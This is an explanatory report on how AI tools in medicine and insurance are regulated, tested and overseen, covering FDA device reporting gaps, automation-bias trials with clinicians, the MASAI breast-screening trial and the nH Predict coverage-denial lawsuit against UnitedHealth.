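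*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered the documents for 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% didn't give their ages. A hospital with many elderly patients usually couldn't have told whether the manufacturer had tested a device on people of that age.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined documents for 903 devices. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there was none for another 24%. Of the 505, only 41 had a prospective study, which follows patients from the start instead of using old records, and 12 had a randomised one. The documents gave results by sex for about 29% of the 505 and by age group for 23%.

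These figures come only from the public summaries. FDA reviewers may receive more detailed results, so a manufacturer may have measured something that its summary leaves out, but the hospital has to ask for it.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues linked 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. The recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation.

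This fits the idea that clinical testing would have caught some of the faults earlier, but the study can't prove it. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. These companies may rush products out, as the researchers suspect, but they may also sell more units and so have more chances to discover a fault, and a recall can also be a sign that someone was checking for faults.

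### Software that the FDA does not review

Many of the predictive tools inside a records system never go through device review. Under a 2016 law, which the FDA interprets in guidance it revised in January 2026, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a brain scan or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
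- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads a patient's record and lists the recommended drugs for high blood pressure, with the guideline attached, would normally be exempt from FDA device review, but one that looks for strokes on brain scans would not. The 2026 revision also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that offers a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Scheduling and billing software is not subject to device review.

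Sepsis alerts are harder to classify. They use ordinary data from the patient's record, but a doctor with a few minutes to respond can't work out how hundreds of decision trees produced a score. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed sepsis alerts as an example of a device. By then, hundreds of hospitals had installed Epic's sepsis model, which the FDA had not reviewed. In 2024 the FDA authorised a different tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, so two neighbouring hospitals could be using sepsis software with very different regulatory histories.

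ONC's argument that safety is the FDA's job doesn't hold for exempt tools, and Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal protection left. The FDA recommends that exempt software come with a description of its data, logic and validation, which gives vendors some reason to keep writing one. But that is advice on how to qualify for the exemption, and nobody certifies the result.

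### Which hospitals test models on their own patients

A hospital that gets less information from vendors has more reason to run its own tests. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., *Health Affairs*, 2025) used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, which found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

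Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they built some of their own, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger system. Building a model takes data scientists, who can also test one. A poorer independent hospital is more likely to use the models its records company supplies and to have nobody who can check them. Such a hospital also has the most to lose from HTI-5, because the model card may have been the only evidence it had.

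The shares were higher in the 2024 federal survey, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Some of the rise is probably real, but the 74% includes hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. In either survey, a hospital could count a six-month silent trial or a quick look at last month's patients as an evaluation.

### What remains of one alert

Even a complete model card and a careful local test show only how a tool performs in general, not what happened to a particular patient.

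Suppose the invented kidney tool gives a patient a 71% risk at 2:10 one morning and alerts the doctor on duty, who dismisses the alert. By the next afternoon the patient needs dialysis. A month later, her family asks why nobody acted. Records systems differ, and hospitals can set them up to store more, but this is a typical pattern:

| Part of the history | What the system usually keeps | What it may lose |
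| --- | --- | --- |
| Test results | Each result and its time | Exactly what the tool had read by 2:10 |
| Score | 71% | How much each result contributed to it |
| Model version | The version running today | The version running that night |
| Threshold | The current setting | The setting that night, if someone has changed it |
| Alert | The time and the doctor's name | Whether the doctor read it |
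| Response | "Dismissed", perhaps with a reason from a menu | What the doctor was actually thinking |
| Treatment | Orders and notes | Whether the alert influenced them |

Some of the missing information may exist elsewhere. For example, the IT department may have an email announcing an upgrade, and the hospital could use its date to work out which version was running. The model card may not help, because HTI-1 requires developers to keep it up to date. By the time the family asks, it may describe a version that the hospital installed after the patient got sick.

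The doctor's reason is the hardest to recover because the log doesn't show why she dismissed the alert. She may have known that the patient had just been given a drug that raises creatinine harmlessly, which would make the dismissal a sensible clinical judgement. Or she may have been dismissing her fortieth alert of the night, which would be a sign that the hospital has set its threshold too low.

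Certified systems must keep an audit log of who opened or changed a patient's record, and when. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* says ONC's original proposal would have dropped several of the criteria for these logs, but Pennic reports that the final rule kept the basic privacy and security requirements. The logs are good for catching an employee who looks up a neighbour's test results, but they record only when a doctor opened a chart, not why she closed it.

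HTI-1 requires systems to be able to record how users respond to alerts based on fixed medical rules, such as drug allergy warnings, and to export those responses for analysis. ONC's examples of responses include accepting, ignoring or overriding the alert. The requirement doesn't cover predictive tools, although a doctor's reason for rejecting a prediction is much harder to guess afterwards than the reason for rejecting a rule-based alert.

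Medicare's trial of AI in approving treatments in advance shows what a hospital could learn from records of human review. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 58% of them, which raised the total to 84%. The public knows this only because Medicare kept the figures and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get them. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals keep similar records of the alerts their staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes.

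The nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham sepsis trial would have had about 250 flagged patients a day at one threshold. Writing a reason for each, at 30 seconds apiece, would take about two hours of staff time a day, and tired doctors would soon start typing "no" instead of a reason. A hospital could instead save the score, inputs, version and threshold automatically for every alert, and ask for a reason on a random tenth of dismissals. That would be enough to find out why doctors usually reject the tool's warnings, but this patient's family would have only a one in ten chance of learning why the doctor dismissed the alert.

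## When clinicians check an AI's advice

Hospitals rely on doctors to notice when software is wrong, much as employers rely on recruiters. In several experiments, recruiters' choices shifted with a biased AI's recommendations. Hospital records rarely show how often doctors catch wrong advice, because nobody marks which advice was wrong. Researchers have therefore given clinicians advice that the researchers knew was wrong and measured how often it misled them.

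### Wrong advice on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

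| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice.

As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong advice were harder than the rest, some of the gap would have appeared even without AI. Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), adds that the AI's advice was wrong far more often than in real systems and that no patient depended on the answers. Rarer errors would do less harm in total, though radiologists might be less prepared for each one.

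A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI had flagged something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers, so experience may protect people better on some tasks than on others.

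An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at those cancers less often and more briefly when they used AI.

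People may be almost as vulnerable to bad advice from a colleague as from an AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy about equally in both cases.

### Explanations as a safeguard

An explanation might help a doctor catch a bad recommendation by showing what it is based on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

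They judged two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately made biased. One such model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy changed as follows:

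| | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | Up 2.9 points | Up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | Down 11.3 points | Down 9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and that difference could be due to chance. For patients over 80, a heatmap might highlight areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. That was a clue to the bias, but the doctor had to notice it and work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of the patient's age.

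Language models can show sources instead of heatmaps. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that answers questions about skin disease and shows passages from guidelines and textbooks. In their study, 46 doctors each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

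In 48 decisions, the doctors' own answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A passage about the right disease or drug could make a wrong answer look well founded.

This part of the evidence is weak because the numbers are small and the researchers did not vary the quality of the passages. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so doctors it had already persuaded may have rated them more generously. The overall improvement might partly come from taking a second look at the question.

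How much someone already knows seems to affect whether an AI's explanation helps or misleads them. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate, and correct ones did no better than no explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a larger study by Xu and colleagues, in which nearly 800 people used AI to diagnose skin conditions. Explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation.

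### Doctors using language models

In most trials with language models, researchers leave the model's answers alone. These three randomised trials each compared doctors who had AI with doctors who did not:

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General medicine, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis with a custom GPT that compares its opinion with the doctor's | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
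| Kidney disease | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The trials scored answers differently, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. The first trial, by Goh and colleagues, involved 50 doctors, and its two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The 70 clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* did clearly better with AI, as did those in the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. In the nephrology trial, the AI rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one, but its comparison group had no other resources, which may have made the AI look more useful.

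In all three studies, doctors with AI scored lower than the AI alone, although the difference in *From Tool to Teammate* was not significant. The doctors must have rejected or overlooked some good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on managing patients' care, GPT-4 improved doctors' scores but they took longer.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group got the original recommendations. The other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, which gave the doctors more mistakes to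 catch than a usually accurate model would have made.

Doctors with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than these averages suggest. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

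Training did not fully protect these doctors from being misled by bad AI advice. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so its results cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Doctors may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is reassuring, but the classifier couldn't detect copying if the chatbot wrote what the doctor would have written anyway. Researchers also can't ethically plant dangerous errors in real patients' assessments, so the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have handled one.

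### Whether doctors lose skill

Doctors who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, software that marks possible growths on the screen raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

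Sánchez describes a 2025 paper in which Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

The doctors may have come to rely on the software's marks, but this was a before-and-after comparison, and the patients may also have changed. For example, if the doctors tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had a lower rate even if the doctors were just as skilled. Seasonal or other trends could also have contributed, and three months is too short to show a lasting loss.

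A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
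| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant.

The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, but the Norwegian doctors in the other study had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any lost skill once they stop using AI.

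Their results can't rule out a lasting loss either. Inexperienced doctors would normally improve during the study, which could hide a decline. Some of them also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI hadn't helped these doctors find more growths, so they may have had little reason to depend on it.

### The Swedish screening trial

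The strongest evidence for combining AI with human review comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The radiologists could see the AI's findings as they read.

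| | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those found between screenings, so they include cancers that the radiologists missed. The AI group had slightly fewer, though the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to check that the rate with AI was not unacceptably higher, and it wasn't. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, close to the 50% that the programme would save by dropping the second reader.

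Some radiologists may still have followed wrong advice. The trial measured the overall result and did not count such errors, so it cannot rule them out, but any harm they caused was smaller than the benefit. The process avoided one of the main risks of automation because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, including those the AI rated as safe. The AI's rating determined only which mammograms got a second reader.

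That first reader matters because the AI can give cancers low scores. The study of AI versions found that the version used in MASAI gave scores below 10 to about 13% of the cancers detected at screening and 55% of interval cancers. A newer version gave scores below 10 to 6.5% of the cancers detected at screening, but did no better on interval cancers. A screening programme that updates its software therefore needs to check whether its cut-off still makes sense.

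Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks most of MASAI's extra cancers were worth finding, since they were mainly small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, such as at the next screening, or never. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how many belong in each group.

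### Why reviewers miss errors

Unlike many reviewers, the radiologists in MASAI could look at the same mammogram as the AI and check its marks in seconds. Checking a language model's diagnosis can take as much thought as diagnosing the patient. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why AI has helped more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested the idea directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, which supports part of the idea.

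Rare errors make careful checking feel pointless. If an AI is wrong once in 200 cases and a doctor needs three minutes to check each one, the doctor will spend ten hours checking for every error found, and the other 199 checks will confirm that the AI was right. Breast screening has a similar problem even without AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer.

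Time pressure makes this worse. A doctor answering alerts on a night shift may have a minute or two for each, and some insurers' doctors have approved denials in bulk. But giving doctors more time isn't enough. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still did worse with bad advice.

Doctors also have to think about blame. Sánchez explains that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. He cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming the use of AI as a possible factor. Rejecting advice can feel riskier because the system logs an override as a deliberate act. Agreeing is also less work if the hospital asks doctors to explain only their overrides.

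In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. For accountability to reduce this bias, a hospital would have to hold doctors accountable for accepting bad advice as well as for rejecting good advice.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to have doctors form their own opinion first. In Xu and colleagues' study of skin conditions, even experienced doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before judging for themselves. But *From Tool to Teammate* compared the two orders and found no significant difference. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when it came second. The AI alone scored 90%, so deferring to it usually helped, and the trial is weak evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

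Doctors can abandon a correct answer even when they judge a case before seeing the AI's advice. The doctors who used CORA always answered first, yet when CORA disagreed with their correct answers, they abandoned a third or more of them. Having the original answers did let Chanda and colleagues count how often the advice helped and harmed.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the mammogram went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This process detected cancer better than conventional reading, but it can't save as much work as MASAI's because it keeps both human readers.

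Doctors can also check an AI's advice against ratings from other AI models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the two cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. A traffic light could also falsely reassure doctors if the other models tend to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

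Another approach is to send doctors only the cases the AI is unsure about. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested this on chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The AI was more consistent on easy X-rays, while doctors did better on difficult ones and on those where the AI had low confidence. Letting the AI read first and pass uncertain cases to doctors was more accurate than either working alone.

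Sending doctors only the cases in which the AI is not confident makes better use of their time, because their judgement is likely to change the result in those cases. But an AI can be confident and wrong, as the biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' study might be for patients over 80. No doctor would see those cases, so a hospital would also need to have doctors review a random sample of the cases in which the AI is confident.

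Sánchez proposes that hospitals track how often doctors override AI and how well they perform without it, though he notes that these measures still need testing. An override rate alone can mislead because it doesn't show whether the rejected advice was wrong. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and each overrides ten. One rejects the ten wrong recommendations and gets every case right. The other rejects ten right ones, accepts all the wrong ones, and gets 20 cases wrong. Hospitals instead need to measure how often doctors reject wrong advice and how often they accept right advice.

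### Loosening oversight in stages

A clinic can also start with close human review and loosen it as evidence builds up. Suppose it lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions, but only from a short list of topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a doctor reviews decisions after they take effect, and after that checks a weekly sample.

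The design puts the closest review at the start, when people know least about how the AI behaves in practice. It also begins with a condition and treatments for which most mistakes should be reversible. Doctors don't have to keep checking every case for years, by which point their attention would be most likely to slip because errors are rare and the work is routine.

But 100 patients can reveal only fairly common problems. If the doctors find no serious errors among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be 0.6%. These limits assume that the doctors catch every error, and the experiments with wrong advice give good reason to doubt that. The early reviews would be better evidence if some of the doctors chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

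The weekly sample has to be large enough for reviewers to notice if the AI gets worse. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them in only about two weeks out of five. Reviewers would also see the prescriptions only after patients had received them. Their findings could lead the developer to fix the AI, but a patient with the wrong cream might find out only if their prescription was one of the 50.

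## Insurance denials and appeals: the nH Predict case

A health insurer that stops paying for a patient's care has to tell the patient, who can then appeal, whereas a patient who gets the wrong treatment may never learn that an AI chose it. The best-known dispute over software in coverage decisions is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in November 2023. The families who are suing say UnitedHealth cut off care using nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth says only doctors deny coverage, and no court has decided who is right.

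### How a plan approves care after a hospital stay

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Members can choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides their Medicare benefits. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer usually makes more money when a member gets less care.

Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only there. A patient who could safely do their rehabilitation exercises at home doesn't qualify. Medicare Advantage plans usually check this before the patient arrives (prior authorisation) and again during the stay.

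UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth does these checks for UnitedHealth's plans and some other insurers. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, collect records and talk to patients, families and facilities. They can approve care but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether the care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors.

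nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry. The tool estimates how long the patient will stay, how much ability they will regain, how much therapy they will have and what help they will need afterwards. Coordinators use the estimates to plan the patient's return home, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. They also use them to help set the date of the next coverage review.

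### What the families allege

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter reports that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

*Minnesota judge* (Hilton, 2025) summarises the allegations of another patient, Carol Clemens, who entered a nursing facility on December 18, 2023, after a blood disorder left her dangerously short of oxygen. Her doctor prescribed a month of therapy, but UnitedHealth ended coverage after ten days and she lost her appeal. She could speak only a few words and couldn't walk without help. She went home on January 3 because she couldn't afford to stay, fell three days later, and soon afterwards went to hospital with a severe brain bleed. By April 2024 she had spent $16,768 of her own money.

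The families say the tool overrode the judgement of patients' own doctors. Their strongest evidence concerns how the company managed its staff. According to Hilton, the news outlet STAT found internal documents in which managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the goal applied to an average across many patients, a coordinator would have to offset stays that ran longer than predicted with shorter ones. The lawsuit also alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the predictions.

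### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth says its medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict to deny coverage. It also says coordinators stopped using the tool in prior authorisation in May 2023. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that Lokken broke his leg and ankle, that appeals were made for him and that his later care wasn't covered, but denies the central allegations.

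The tool could affect who loses coverage even if every doctor ignored its prediction, because it helps set when reviews happen. Suppose each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending payment, independent of the others. A patient whom naviHealth reviews once, on day 23, has a 10% chance of losing coverage too soon. If a low prediction leads to reviews on days 17, 20 and 23, the chance rises to 27%. An auditor could not detect this effect from a log showing that a doctor signed every denial.

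A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital stays rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. That fits the families' account, but naviHealth had brought its own staff and procedures as well as the software, and the pandemic disrupted hospital care in 2020. To isolate the software's effect, a researcher would need to compare decisions the same staff made about similar patients with and without the software.

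### What the court will decide

On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the families' seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court can consider whether the company kept that promise.

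The ruling let the case proceed but narrowed it considerably. The court will decide whether UnitedHealth's doctors really made the coverage decisions. It will not decide whether nH Predict is accurate or whether Lokken needed a twentieth day of rehabilitation, so UnitedHealth could win or lose regardless of how good the tool is.

UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used the tool in place of doctors for the named patients. The court refused in September 2025, partly because splitting the process would cause delay and duplicate work, according to Becker’s *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

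On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over many of its internal records. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers these main subjects:

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth can withhold |
| --- | --- |
| Documents that discuss nH Predict, including its goals and whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions | The tool's source code, data, rules and medical guidelines |
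| Policies and training for nursing-facility reviews since January 2017 | Policies for facilities where it doesn't use the tool |
| Performance and pay records for coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records for all other naviHealth employees |
| Savings it expected on care after hospital stays when it bought naviHealth | General figures on revenue and profits |
| Its AI review board's records on nH Predict | Internal investigations of its other AI tools |

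The company must also identify the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

The families can therefore learn much more than the applicants suing Workday, who couldn't get its customers' data from it. The pay and performance records could show whether coordinators had a reason to follow the prediction. But without the code and data, the families' experts can't rerun the tool on a patient. The public will learn even less because the documents won't be released, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

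### The dispute over premiums

In August 2026, the two sides were arguing about money. One of the families' theories is that members overpaid for their plans because they paid for reviews by doctors that they didn't get. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) traces this theory to the original complaint. Overpayment would suit a class action because a court could calculate it without deciding how much care each person needed.

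UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which bars private lawsuits that challenge prices a regulator has approved. Medicare approves the plans' rates every year. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) adds that many members pay no premium. The families replied that the company had known about their theory for years and waited too long. Elkins allowed the defence on September 1, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), but didn't rule on whether it is correct.

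The court has not certified a class. Its May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until December 31, 2026 to ask for one and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. In September, Elkins asked for proposals to extend the remaining deadlines, so the trial may be later. Between February and August 2026, representatives of the estates of Carol Clemens and William Hull replaced those two patients in the case.

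### Why the "90% error rate" is not an error rate

The lawsuit's most quoted claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which Potter explains is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*, reports that the families allege reversal rates of more than 90% for claims and more than 80% for prior authorisation. According to Potter, the families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

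Suppose a plan issues 1,000 denials, ten patients appeal and nine win. The reversal rate is 90%, but nobody has checked the other 990 denials. For simplicity, assume that the appeals reached the right answer every time:

| If this share of the 990 unappealed denials was wrong | Wrong denials in total | Error rate among all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 207 | 20.7% |
| 50% | 504 | 50.4% |
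| All | 999 | 99.9% |

The same 90% reversal rate fits every row. With an appeal rate of 0.2%, the plan would have only two appeals to go on.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But the sickest patients may have the strongest cases and the least energy to pursue them. A reversal also doesn't always mean the plan made a mistake with the information it had, since the appeal may have succeeded because a doctor sent a missing therapy report.

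A wrong denial also does not prove that the prediction was wrong. If nH Predict estimates 17 days and the patient goes home on day 17 because coverage has ended, the prediction will look accurate. Testing the tool would require patients whose coverage continued for as long as they needed care.

### What a random re-review would show

The plan could instead pick 200 of the 1,000 denials at random and give the files to independent doctors. The doctors should see the records as they stood on the day of the denial, without the prediction or the plan's decision. If they found that 60 denials were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 30%, with a plausible range of about 24% to 36%. The estimate would cover patients who never appealed, though it would depend on the records being complete and the doctors being right.

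The inspector general at HHS published a similar review of Medicare Advantage as a whole in 2022. Reviewers examined a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials by 15 large insurers during one week in June 2019, and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The same office had earlier found that insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed from 2014 to 2016. The two figures cover different years and types of denial, but the gap between them shows how far the reversal rate on appeal can be from the error rate across all denials.

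The 13% comes from a sample that covered many insurers and many kinds of care, so it isn't an estimate for nH Predict. But if the same share of 3 million denials were wrong, insurers would have refused 390,000 requests they should have approved.

### How an appeal works

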